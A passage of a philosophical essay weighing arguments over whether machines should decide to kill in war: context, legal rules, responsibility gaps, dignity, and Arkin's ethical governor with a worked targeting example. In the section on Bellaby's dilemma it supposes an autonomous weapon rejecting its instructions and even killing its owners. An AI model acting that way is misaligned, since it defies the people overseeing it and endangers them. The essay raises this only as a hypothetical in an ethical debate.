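The ICRC's guidance supports much of Scharre's legal reading. It counts a lookout in an ambush as a direct participant, and the experts the ICRC consulted discussed a civilian woman who kept peeking into a building to show attackers where troops had taken cover. But Scharre's team did not know about the radio at the time. They strongly suspected a child with goats, and the presumption of civilian status arguably still protected her. The ICRC would also protect someone who was totally unaware of her part, as a five-year-old might be. Under its disputed view that force must not exceed what is necessary,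 the soldiers would have had to consider stopping her or taking the radio.

The law clearly permits the soldiers to use force against the girl only if they know about the radio and she knows what she is doing. If both are true, the case does show a difference between what is legal and what is ethical. Restraint also looks more dangerous than it may at first, because the fighters she called could have killed the whole team.

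Scharre thinks a machine programmed to kill lawful combatants would have attacked the girl. That is true of the program he describes, but a programmer could add a rule against attacking children, just as a commander can put one in the rules of engagement. A defender of the argument from context would answer that Scharre's team needed no such rule. The soldiers ruled out the shot without discussing it, and they would presumably have ruled out many other things that nobody has thought to write down.

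In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer discusses cases that don't involve children, in which soldiers had an enemy in their sights but were reluctant to shoot because he was so plainly unready to fight. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when a half-dressed man ran along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, could not bring himself to shoot an Austrian who was lighting a cigarette. Walzer accepts that both enemy soldiers were legitimate targets.

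A vision system could learn to recognise a cigarette or a pair of falling trousers. Giving it a reason to treat them as grounds for mercy would be harder, when no rule mentions them and shooting offers a military advantage. It isn't obvious that the soldiers were right to hold their fire. The man Orwell spared could have shot one of Orwell's friends the next morning. Orwell also admitted to being a poor shot and to thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench.

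In another of Walzer's cases, Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, saw a German soldier taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. He handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man. Graves and the sergeant saw much the same scene and had much the same knowledge of the war, yet they made different choices. So even if context is necessary to answer the ethical question, it is not enough by itself.

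### Why following the law takes context

Phelps gives machines some chance with the legal question, presumably because it looks like a matter of applying rules. In *LAWS and the Law* (2022), Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy argues that this is much harder than it looks. He is responding to roboticist Ronald Arkin's suggestion that autonomous weapons might obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do. Schieman accepts that greater consistency would be a good moral reason to build them, but describes three difficulties such a machine would have to overcome.

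First, the law contains very different kinds of rules. A computer instruction such as "If the value is 1, write 0" specifies exactly when it applies and what to do. A rule such as "treat people with respect" covers a vast range of conduct without specifying any of it. Laws fall at every point between these two extremes, and some command, while others permit or forbid. In targeting, a no-strike list is close to the computer instruction, while the duty to take feasible precautions is much closer to the rule about respect.

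Schieman's second difficulty is that the meaning of words shifts. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. This rule could be very restrictive or restrict very little, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. People settle the meaning largely through social norms and the situation at hand, and norms differ between communities. Schieman finds the same problem when he tells his son not to hit people, because he intends exceptions for self-defence but struggles to state them all.

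The third difficulty, which Schieman calls global reasoning, is that soldiers rarely apply one rule alone. They have to reconcile it with other rules, past cases and its purpose. For example, the Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counterinsurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let troops fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even when the occupants seemed to be giving life-saving care, because insurgents also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. A program can look for the emblem, but if an unmarked pickup stops beside a wounded man, the missing emblem is little help in determining whether the driver came to treat him or to collect his rifle.

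Schieman considers the objection that a weapon may not need to follow the law, in the sense of understanding a rule and acting because of it, as long as its behaviour complies. A machine trained on many examples of lawful conduct might comply without containing any statement of the law, and civilians would be just as safe. Schieman has some sympathy for this, but he replies that such a machine would learn at best something closely resembling the law. It might learn never to target civilians, or it might learn not to target them other things being equal, and its makers could not tell which by looking inside it. The difference would show up in unfamiliar cases, where systems trained on data have tended to do worst.

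That reply is persuasive against a classifier trained on past strikes but weaker against a general-purpose model, which can be given the text of the rule when it assesses a new case. Even then, the model's output may not reliably follow the rule. Schieman himself says it is an empirical question whether machines can overcome these difficulties, and he doesn't rule out that they soon will.

If Schieman is right, every part of the legal question requires context, not just reading hostile intent, so Phelps's distinction between that question and the ethical and moral ones is less sharp than it looks. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a lawyer who used to advise commanders on targets remarks that doubt "almost always exists in targeting operations". But if engineers built a machine that handled context well enough to answer the legal question reliably, Phelps could no longer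 cite lack of context as a general reason why it must fail the ethical and moral questions.

### A commander's mistake

Ramos argued in October 2026 that "AI computes; it does not judge". A child crouching by the road in a war zone could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A figure in an upstairs window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to fire. Soldiers infer intent from behaviour and social cues, while a computer compares arrays of pixels with patterns it has learned.

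Ramos's main example is awkward for this position. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, using high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight. By his own account, Ramos got it wrong even with elite soldiers, air support and working radios.

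Ramos answers by separating informing a decision from making it. He grants that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but denies that the software should therefore have made the decision. His position is coherent, and the example gives little support to the opposite view. Every report supported the same conclusion, so a machine relying on those reports might well have fired too.

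But the example does not show human judgement succeeding where computation fails. Kevin Jon Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally, and Ramos's candour about the ridge supports that complaint. Ramos wishes he had been warned that the pieces did not fit together, and noticing this is a good part of what people mean by grasping context. If a machine could do that well enough to correct a platoon leader, Ramos would need another reason for not letting it decide. That reason may be responsibility. Ramos recalls immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, and a program that combines sensor feeds cannot take responsibility in that way.

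### General-purpose models

The main reply to the argument from context is that it was framed for narrow AI. In 2018 Scharre wrote that AI programs could identify objects in images but could not draw them together "to understand the big picture". General-purpose models now do some of this. Given a photograph of a boy with a plastic pistol, a report that the district is celebrating a holiday, and the rules of engagement, such a model can produce an assessment that uses all three, without anyone first building a category for holidays. The argument needs machines to respond only to features picked out in advance, and that is no longer true of every machine, though how reliably these models use what they receive has to be tested. *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that the pace of change was a major problem for any ban or regulation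 based on the technology of the day, and the same problem applies to an argument based on that technology.

A model can take a local holiday into account only if somebody tells it about the holiday. A platoon leader who has walked through a village every day for a month knows a great deal that no one has entered into a system. The problem is access to information, so a more capable model would not solve it. It also affects a drone pilot on another continent.

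Weapons now in use may also contain something much simpler than a general-purpose model. Luke Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones that their operators could no longer control. Their developers had trained them to target fuel canisters, and the drones had found some near a petrol station. One drone exploded near three people running for shelter and killed them. The choice of target is a better example of missing context than the deaths, because by Moffett's account that drone had miscalculated its flight path. A fuel canister may supply an army truck or a family car, and a system that recognises canisters cannot tell which. Moffett thinks treating them all as targets was probably a war crime. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes the most urgent problem as the spread of modern machine learning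 into a wider set of situations than older, more tightly bounded autonomous weapons had to deal with.

The claim about context is empirical, so some test result should be able to count against it. Testers could use pairs of scenes that differ in a single fact, such as the girl with the goats, with and without a radio. The facts would have to be of kinds absent from the system's training, and some testers would have to play an enemy trying to deceive it. Suppose the system changed its answer when the fact mattered, kept it when the fact did not, and held fire or asked for more information when something important was missing. If it did this about as well as experienced soldiers with the same information, it would be wrong to say that this machine lacked the context to judge. A high score at recognising rifles would not be enough, and neither would a well-written explanation, which may have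 little to do with how the system reached its answer.

The ethical question is harder to test because the example of Graves and his sergeant shows that there are no agreed correct answers. Testers could still check whether the machine's answers change with the facts that thoughtful soldiers consider relevant, and whether they stay within the range of what such soldiers would do. Ramos might reject even a perfect result, arguing that computing an answer is never the same as judging. His objection would then no longer depend on what information machines can take in, and no improvement in their performance could resolve it.

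## The case that no machine could be entitled to answer

Several philosophers think a machine has no standing to choose whom to kill, even if it would always choose as a good soldier would. Similarly, a spectator in court may hear the same evidence as the jury and reach the same verdict, but the court cannot send a defendant to prison on the spectator's word. If these philosophers are right, Phelps has the premise he needs for his "never", because better performance would not answer their objection. But their arguments forbid different things, and some leave much of the legal question open to machines.

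### Judgement and the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser complained in 2015 that most objections to autonomous weapons rested on defects that engineers might fix. They wanted an objection that would hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a post on John Danaher's philosophy blog, sets out their first attempt roughly as follows:

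1. A weapon could exercise moral judgement only if someone could write moral judgement down as a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can do that.
3. So no weapon can exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has respectable support. John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would seem wrong in some cases. Orwell's decision to spare a half-dressed soldier is a fair example. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement works through general principles at all.

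The first premise is the weak point. Danaher replied that a machine can learn from sample cases without anyone listing the principles for it. In 2015 that was partly a prediction, but developers now train large language models in much this way, and the models' answers to moral questions don't come from a list that anybody wrote. A defender could reply that such a model still runs a program step by step. But the steps are arithmetic, and McDowell never denied that something like arithmetic might underlie judgement. It may do so in the brain too. So the argument fails as it stands. If it had worked, it would also have stopped machines from answering the legal question, since "excessive" and "feasible" are no easier to turn into a list than "cruel".

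Purves and his colleagues also suspect that moral judgement needs consciousness or practical wisdom, which they think no computer will have. They may be right, but this is a disputed claim about minds and does not follow from any claim about rules.

Even a machine without moral judgement might be the better choice. Danaher imagines a soldier whose judgement is sound but who is slow and sees badly, and so picks the wrong target 20% of the time. A machine that cannot use moral reasons at all picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Purves and his colleagues concede some of the force of this, and fall back on a second argument:

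1. Anyone who decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine does not act for reasons, because it cannot take anything to count for or against an act.
3. So when a machine decides to kill, something is missing that ought to be there, even if it picks the right target.

They support the first premise with two imagined soldiers. One is a sociopath who follows every rule but is unmoved by the reasons for the rules. The other is a racist who kills only lawful targets, but out of hatred. Most people would be uneasy about sending either of them to war, although neither does anything a good soldier wouldn't do.

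They also appeal to the requirement of right intention in the just war tradition, the long line of thought about when war is justified and how to fight it. But Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, lists right intention among the conditions for going to war, not the conditions for fighting it. Applying it to a single shot is an extra, controversial step.

Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, replies that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal. An army has to choose between troops who will probably act for the right reasons and machines that cannot act for the wrong ones, and Young thinks the machines are morally preferable. This answers the example of the racist soldier well, since a machine has no hatred to act on. The sociopath is more like the machine, but part of the unease about him is fear of what he will do in situations the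 rules don't cover, which the example excludes by stipulation. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the argument as unsound. Purves and his colleagues claim only that the missing reasons count against using the machine, and that a large enough advantage in avoiding mistakes could outweigh this objection. That modest version of the argument probably survives, but it cannot show that using the machine is always wrong.

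It also has little bearing on the legal question. A soldier who shoots a lawful target out of hatred has broken no rule of targeting, so a machine is at no legal disadvantage for lacking motives. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh goes much further, arguing that people could make robots into "unbiased engines of legal purpose" and that the values behind the rule of law favour using them. The argument also concerns only weapons that kill people, since no one needs a moral reason of this kind to shoot down a rocket. Its proponents accept that it would count even against a landmine sophisticated enough to spare civilians, though they grant that such a mine would be an improvement in that respect.

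### Who answers for the deaths

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft under AI control that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should stand trial here. His argument runs:

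1. It is wrong to use a weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. Nobody can fairly bear responsibility for deaths that a highly autonomous weapon chooses to cause.
3. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow reaches the second premise by elimination. The programmers may have warned the buyers about the weapon's limits, and they could not predict what a system that learns would do. The commander's orders influenced the machine but did not determine its choice. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts independently enough that no adult is really in control, yet understands too little to be blamed.

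Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. Sparrow did not find one in the weapons of 2007, which he thought comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. He still sees little sign of one in the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. In *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, an interview Jacobin published in September 2026, he pointed out that people had chosen to target gas cylinders, to launch the drone and to point it at that particular service station.

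Some critics think Sparrow dismissed the machine too quickly. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a robot able to tell friend from foe should also be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. Responding to blame might well make it a better robot, but on Sparrow's account, a family who watched engineers correct the machine that killed their son would not have seen anyone punished.

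The commander is a better candidate. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that the case for a gap wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether the weapon does harm. A colonel who sends a machine after a retreating army, knowing that nobody has tested whether it recognises a surrender, is to blame even before it drops a bomb. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, suggests that commanders could answer for robots much as they now answer for their units. They would then have a strong incentive to use robots only where they were confident of the result.

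The harder case is a careful colonel who studies good test results and picks a suitable place and time, but whose machine still bombs prisoners. Horowitz doubts that it would be fair to hold her to account. But war already includes deaths like this. In 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft, and nobody was held personally accountable for the malfunction. Sparrow's first premise concerns what typically happens when an army uses a weapon, so it allows for accidents. If thorough testing makes such massacres rare, they are accidents too, and his premise no longer applies. If they remain common despite testing, a colonel who launches the weapon anyway is reckless and can fairly be held to account. So the argument does not seem to show that an army could never use such a weapon without leaving a gap in responsibility.

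Himmelreich's reply leaves out Sparrow's claim that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know the reasons for the killing as well as who was responsible. A commander can accept the blame without knowing why the machine chose that column. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision may not help much, as Sparrow pointed out, because a pilot who fires on an aircraft that software has marked as hostile may not know why the software marked it.

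Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, makes a related complaint in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026). She says that years of scholarship have not closed the responsibility gap in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, and concludes that it is a relation between persons, in which the people subjected to force count as humans and not as data points. Military programmes for "responsible AI" mostly focus on making systems comply with the law, but she notes that lawful conduct may still be unethical. On this view, appointing an officer to take the blame might satisfy the legal requirements without anyone having answered to the people harmed.

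*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly distinguishes traceability from accountability. A log can show who pressed which button, but it cannot make that person answer for the result. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, relies more on procedure, proposing named accountability roles, audits against benchmarks the developers have not seen, and tiered thresholds for deployment. These measures could meet much of Schwarz's demand if the named person had to understand the weapon well enough to explain its choices and had the power to refuse to field it. The origin of a word doesn't show that a commander cannot answer to the bereaved for what a machine did. Schwarz gives a good reason to deny that the machine can be responsible, but showing that it should not be allowed to make the choice requires a further argument.

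The responsibility gap applies to the legal question as much as to the ethical and moral ones, because Sparrow's example is a war crime and a court needs a defendant. The objection concerns deaths, so it does not apply to a system that only intercepts missiles. Sparrow also finds it hard to get very worried about a modern anti-tank mine, which can tell an armoured vehicle from a tractor and so, "in a sense, chooses its target".

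### Respect for the person killed

A machine might attack only lawful targets, with a general ready to answer for every death, and some people would still object on behalf of the enemy soldier it kills. Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people must not delegate the authority to kill to an automated process. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported in 2013 that machines have neither morality nor mortality and so should not hold the power of life and death over people. The reasoning they share is roughly this:

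1. Respect for a person requires that whoever decides to kill that person can grasp what killing is, and could hold back because of it.
2. A machine cannot grasp what killing is.
3. So an army that lets a machine decide to kill someone fails to respect that person, even if a soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot.

Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that people use "dignity" too loosely in this debate, and that for those under the bombs it makes little difference whether there is a pilot in the aircraft. The civilians whom a more accurate machine would spare have dignity too. A villager whose chance of death is one in ten with a thoughtful gunner and one in twenty with a machine has a good reason to prefer the machine. This makes it hard to treat dignity as outweighing everything else, though it does not refute the argument from dignity, because people can be wronged without being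 made worse off.

Another objection is that shells and mines understand nothing either. Defenders of the argument answer that a shell makes no decision, and that the gunner, who does, knows what killing is. But an artillery officer who shells a wood makes a decision about the wood and may know nothing about the particular men in it. They die without anyone having considered sparing them. If respect requires someone to consider the individual, much of ordinary warfare does not meet that requirement.

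Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, made this kind of objection to Sparrow, calling the moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, had concluded that the earlier objections left room for autonomous weapons in some restricted settings, and that the case against them needed an account of respect. In his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), he acknowledged how hard it is to show that any weapon is evil in itself. Even anti-personnel mines can defend a fixed installation from inside a marked and fenced field. He answered that using certain weapons expresses contempt for the people they kill. But what expresses contempt depends partly on convention, and conventions change. Some naval officers, for example, once thought the submarine a dishonourable weapon. Sparrow may therefore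 have a reason not to use autonomous weapons now, but it need not hold for ever.

Purves and Jenkins later tried to give a better argument, with Michael Skerker, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They admit that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing. They suggest that soldiers are parties to a kind of contract, in which each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other human combatants, who can understand the value of a life. On their view, a commander cannot transfer this permission to attack to a robot, so a commander who sends one breaks the contract.

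Of these arguments, the contract argument comes closest to showing that a machine lacks the *entitlement* to kill, whatever its abilities. But it is doubtful that conscripts have agreed to such a contract. And if soldiers have agreed to let an unseen missile crew kill them from a hundred miles away, it isn't obvious why they would have refused to let a robot do so. The contract may explain many people's unease without showing that it is justified.

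Arguments from respect apply only to weapons that kill people, and the Red Cross's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people draws a similar line. But the line is not clean, because a tank usually has three or four people inside it. If it is wrong for a machine to choose to kill them when they are on foot, it is not obviously right when they are in a tank, so Sparrow's lack of concern about anti-tank mines is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the dignity argument. Arguments from respect seem to leave considerable room for machines to help with the legal question. For example, it is not disrespectful to anyone to use a program that tells an officer a target is protected and leaves the decision to the officer.

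### Bellaby's dilemma

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, thinks people get into difficulty by confusing two kinds of machine. One acts autonomously, meaning without supervision but within limits set by its code. The other would have autonomy, meaning that it could reflect on its own principles and reject them. From this he builds a dilemma:

1. An AI weapon is either a tool bound by its programming or an agent with autonomy.
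2. If it is a tool, its human masters bear full responsibility for killings that they can neither control nor reasonably predict.
3. If it is an agent, it may reject its instructions, which makes it too unreliable to use as a weapon.
4. So it is wrong to replace the human in either case.

In the first case, Bellaby finds nearly the opposite of a responsibility gap. He assigns responsibility by asking who owed a duty of care, who knew or should have known the likely results, and whose actions made a difference. The soldier who presses the launch button bears little responsibility, since somebody else would have pressed it. Senior commanders and the politicians who authorised the weapon bear the most, and the programmers bear some. Responsibility does not shrink as more people share it, so each of them might bear all of it. Bellaby objects that they would have to accept blame and punishment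 for choices they had no part in, as if they had made them.

In the second case, an agent that started from a right to life and reasoned impartially would have no built-in preference for its own side. It might conclude that killing its owners would lead to less harm overall, or that hunger and global warming threatened more lives than the enemy did.

Neither half of the argument is as strong as it appears. Commanders control whether to launch a tool, and they can predict its behaviour to varying degrees. They have good reason not to launch an unpredictable tool, but one that behaves as expected within a small, well-tested range of situations leaves them about as much control as artillery does. As for the agent, Bellaby says that a human soldier can always refuse an order and is expected to refuse an unethical one. If being able to refuse does not disqualify the soldier, it cannot be enough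 to disqualify the machine. Bellaby could answer that soldiers' refusals are easier to foresee because they share a human sense of what matters, whereas a machine's values might change unpredictably. That is a sensible worry about reliability, but people can test reliability, and the argument was supposed to hold even for a machine that chose well.

The dilemma may also leave out a third possibility. Bellaby requires an agent to be able to revise all its assumptions, including the logic it uses to revise them, and it is doubtful that any human can. A general-purpose model may decline an instruction and give reasons, but it does not rebuild its values from nothing, so it fits neither side of the dilemma comfortably. For now, most writers would class machines as tools. *AI and the future of IR* (2024) finds that they lack the "reflexive autonomy" that moral agency requires, and Bain, who adopts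 Bellaby's distinction, says that no weapon yet has full autonomy. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* makes a broader objection. It rejects the arguments of Sparrow and of Purves and his colleagues, and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

The first half of Bellaby's dilemma covers all three questions because it concerns responsibility for harm. He excludes from it systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, because they respond to a simple stimulus without evaluating anything, so they are automatic and not really autonomous. The second half would apply to any fully autonomous armed machine, even one sent only against other machines, because nobody could be sure it would attack only machines.

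### Whether killing must stay hard

Phelps's argument that war must have a human cost is about the person who kills. In full, it needs something like the following:

1. Killing in war is acceptable only if it is hard for whoever does it.
2. Nothing is hard for a machine in this sense.
3. So a machine should not do the killing.

Phelps's own career raises a problem, because critics said for years that drones had made killing easy. His book *On Killing Remotely* disputes this. A drone crew may watch a man for weeks, see him with his children, kill him, and then keep the drone overhead to look at what is left. Horowitz cites research finding that drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at rates similar to those of pilots in the cockpit. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed more than a thousand US Air Force drone operators for a study published in 2014 and found that about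 4% reported symptoms meeting the criteria for PTSD. That rate was well below common estimates for troops returning from deployment, but not negligible.

Phelps's concern is closer to moral injury than to PTSD. In *War and Technology*, French quotes a definition of moral injury as a disruption of people's confidence that they or others will behave justly. A drone pilot could lose that confidence without having PTSD symptoms, while another might develop the symptoms after an attack on the base without feeling that anyone had done wrong. So the figures support only the fairly limited conclusion that distance alone does not make killing painless. They cannot show how launching a machine that chose its own targets would affect people.

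Others see the suffering of soldiers as a reason to build such machines. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) opposes a ban partly because these weapons could spare soldiers psychological and moral harm. French doubts that handing over the decision would prevent this harm so easily. She gives the example of a combat medic whose program decides which casualties to treat first. A medic who disagrees with the program may still feel guilty about a patient who dies, just as survivors feel guilty even when they had no other option. If launching a weapon is similar, soldiers might still suffer this harm when a machine makes the decision.

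The difficulty people have in killing may be worth keeping if it makes them more careful. French describes Michael Campbell, a US Marine colonel in Somalia in 1992, who was ordered to destroy three tanks near a poor civilian community. As his unit approached, the turrets swung towards it, and his men begged to fire first. He refused, without being sure why. The hatches opened and children climbed out. They had been playing in the tanks, which their crews had abandoned overnight. A man who found killing easy might have fired. But if the crews had been inside, Campbell's hesitation could have killed the marines around him, so this argument depends on how often hesitation saves the right people. It would lose its force against a machine that chose as well as a good soldier.

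The difficulty of killing might also restrain whole armies and governments. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, argues that ethics disappears once armed forces can inflict violence on a large scale at machine speed. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, warn that a system's apparent precision and neutrality can mask moral disengagement, although they would still authorise systems that give clear, explainable reasons for their actions. Even a weapon that killed only lawful targets could weaken restraint, because a government that can kill without endangering its own people may become too willing to do so. The danger is real, but long-range missiles and remotely piloted drones also create it, because they too reduce the risk to the side using force.

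The remaining defence, that a killer owes it to the dead to find the killing hard, is difficult to accept literally. If doctors found a treatment that prevented PTSD in drone crews, hardly anyone would withhold it to keep killing hard. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* describes a more plausible idea that it calls moral residue, the wrong that remains even after a leader has chosen the best of several bad options. Somebody ought to recognise that wrong, perhaps by apologising to a family or changing the rule that led to the death. This requires a person who takes the killing seriously, but that person could be the commander who sent the machine.

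Phelps's argument does not affect the legal question, because the law requires soldiers to take care, not to suffer. The argument also applies only to killing people, so he can consistently recommend counter-drone weapons.

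## The case that ethical limits can be built into the weapon

Phelps wants killing to stay hard for the person who does it, whereas the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, sees combat's effect on people as a reason to hand some of the killing to machines. Frightened or angry soldiers sometimes shoot people they should not, and training reduces this only so far, but a robot need not feel fear or anger. Arkin thinks it is worth trying to build one that obeys the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement more reliably than soldiers do, because fewer civilians would die if it worked.

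Much of the case depends on a robot not needing to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether the man walking towards him has a bomb under his coat may die if he waits to find out. A commander can order a robot to wait and accept its loss. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors and to combine more information before firing than a person could. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin thinks robots need not have this tendency. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their violations, and soldiers who knew this might behave better.

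Arkin expects a robot to behave more ethically than soldiers do, though not perfectly. In a US military survey in Iraq, about a tenth of soldiers admitted mistreating civilians. He lists software that can reliably tell fighters from civilians among the problems still to be solved, and says it is too early to know whether the project will succeed. His argument that a robot can wait because it is expendable is probably his best, but it applies mainly when the robot is alone. If the man in the coat is walking towards a crowded checkpoint, the robot's expendability does not protect the crowd.

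### The ethical governor

In 2009 Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech, with money from the US Army Research Office, published a design for the component that would enforce the limits. The laboratory called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within a safe speed. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and it can block or modify a lethal action but not propose one.

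In the design's notation, P is the set of all responses the robot can produce, such as turning, taking a picture or firing. The lethal responses form a subset, P_lethal, which has an ethical part, P_l-ethical, and an unethical part, P_l-unethical. Whatever response ρ (rho) reaches the weapons must satisfy

ρ ∉ P_l-unethical

If the proposed response belongs to the unethical part, the governor replaces it with the null response, and the robot does not fire.

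Nobody could list every unethical response beforehand, so the governor tests each proposed response against a set of constraints, C. Some forbid an attack (C_forbidden), such as the ban on attacking hospitals. Others oblige the robot to attack (C_obligate), such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Each constraint includes a logical formula, a plain-language description and a switch that turns it on or off, so commanders can withdraw an outdated rule. Legal constraints stay in long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission, while those from the mission's rules of engagement go into short-term memory.

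The robot's perception software labels each object with a class p and a certainty λ (lambda). Before the mission somebody sets a threshold τ (tau) for each class. Once a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, a proposed attack has to pass four tests:

1. The target's certainty reaches the threshold: λ ≥ τ.
2. Every formula in C_forbidden is false.
3. At least one formula in C_obligate is true.
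4. A search finds a weapon and a release point that would do an acceptable amount of collateral damage.

The search begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The program tries each release point from which that weapon would work, discards any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected death and damage. It then checks the result against a table that limits collateral damage according to the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. The table allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and even high damage at level 5. If the damage is too great, the program moves to the next weapon, and if none remain, the robot does not fire. The laboratory described the values in the table as purely hypothetical.

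People can override the governor, either to stop an attack it has permitted or to release one it has blocked. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan express this as F = G XOR O, where G is the governor's permission to fire, O is the operator's override and F is the final permission. XOR, or "exclusive or", makes F true when exactly one of G and O is true. One operator can stop an attack at once. Releasing a blocked attack requires coded authorisation from two people, and the system immediately reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out this second kind of override entirely, so that the system can only err by not firing.

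The two-person rule also prevents an accident that the formula would otherwise allow. With a single button, an operator who pressed it to stop an attack just as the governor withdrew permission would unlock the weapon instead.

The laboratory tested the governor in simulation. One test re-enacts an incident that the Associated Press reported in 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. A drone finds enemy fighters in a cemetery, inside an area where it may attack, and its steering software proposes to attack any enemy it recognises. The governor receives a list of statements about the target, including that the drone has identified it and that it is near a cultural landmark. One of the prohibitions has this formula:

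TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

Both parts are true, so the prohibition applies. The governor blocks the attack and reports which constraint was responsible.

The drone withheld fire because of where the fighters were, and it would have done the same if they had been setting up mortars among the graves. If they had buried their friend in an open field, none of the prohibitions the laboratory listed for this test would have protected them. The constraint as stated in words forbids attacks *on* cultural property, while the formula forbids attacks on anything *near* it. This change, made in translating the law into code, happened to make the drone more cautious, but another translator's change might not.

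### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a drone has orders to destroy mobile rocket launchers. It finds a truck parked between a clinic and a farmhouse, and its steering software proposes an attack. The table shows what the governor needs before it can test the proposal.

| Input | Value | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the truck a launcher? | Certainty 0.93, threshold 0.90 | A classifier; the commander who set the threshold |
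| Are the two men beside it combatants? | Yes | A classifier, or a rule that counts anyone beside a launcher as a combatant |
| Is the truck inside the permitted area? | Yes | The officer who drew the boundary |
| Would an attack damage the clinic? | From some release points | Whoever marked the clinic on the map; engineers' figures for the blast |
| Does an order require an attack? | Yes | The author of the mission's rules of engagement |
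| What is the military value of the target? | 3 out of 5 | A planner |
| How many people are in the farmhouse? | Four | A planner's assumption |

The drone carries a bomb with a 90% chance of destroying the launcher and a small missile with an 80% chance. The program checks the bomb first. From the best release point that spares the clinic, the bomb would probably kill or injure two people in the farmhouse. Two casualties count as medium damage in the table, and medium damage is acceptable at level 3, so the governor permits the bomb.

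The missile would probably have hurt nobody in the farmhouse, but the program never evaluated it, because the published search stops at the first acceptable weapon. If the planner had entered 2 for the military value, medium damage would have been too much, and the program would have moved on to the missile. An engineer could rewrite the search to compare all the weapons before choosing, but it isn't obvious that the missile is the right choice. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, the bomb's ten-point higher chance of stopping it may save more people than the bomb would hurt.

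The truck might instead be carrying irrigation pipes. If the classifier's confidence scores are accurate, about one in fourteen objects that it scores at 0.93 is not a launcher. The governor in this example has no other way to detect the mistake, so every step of its logic could work correctly and the drone would still kill two farmers.

### Whose answer it is

In this engagement the governor seems to have applied other people's answers. The planner who typed a 3 decided roughly how much danger to the people in the farmhouse was acceptable, and the engineer who made the search stop early decided how thoroughly the drone should search for a better option. A gunner who obeys a commander's ban on strikes likely to kill children is also applying someone else's answer, and the ban still protects the children.

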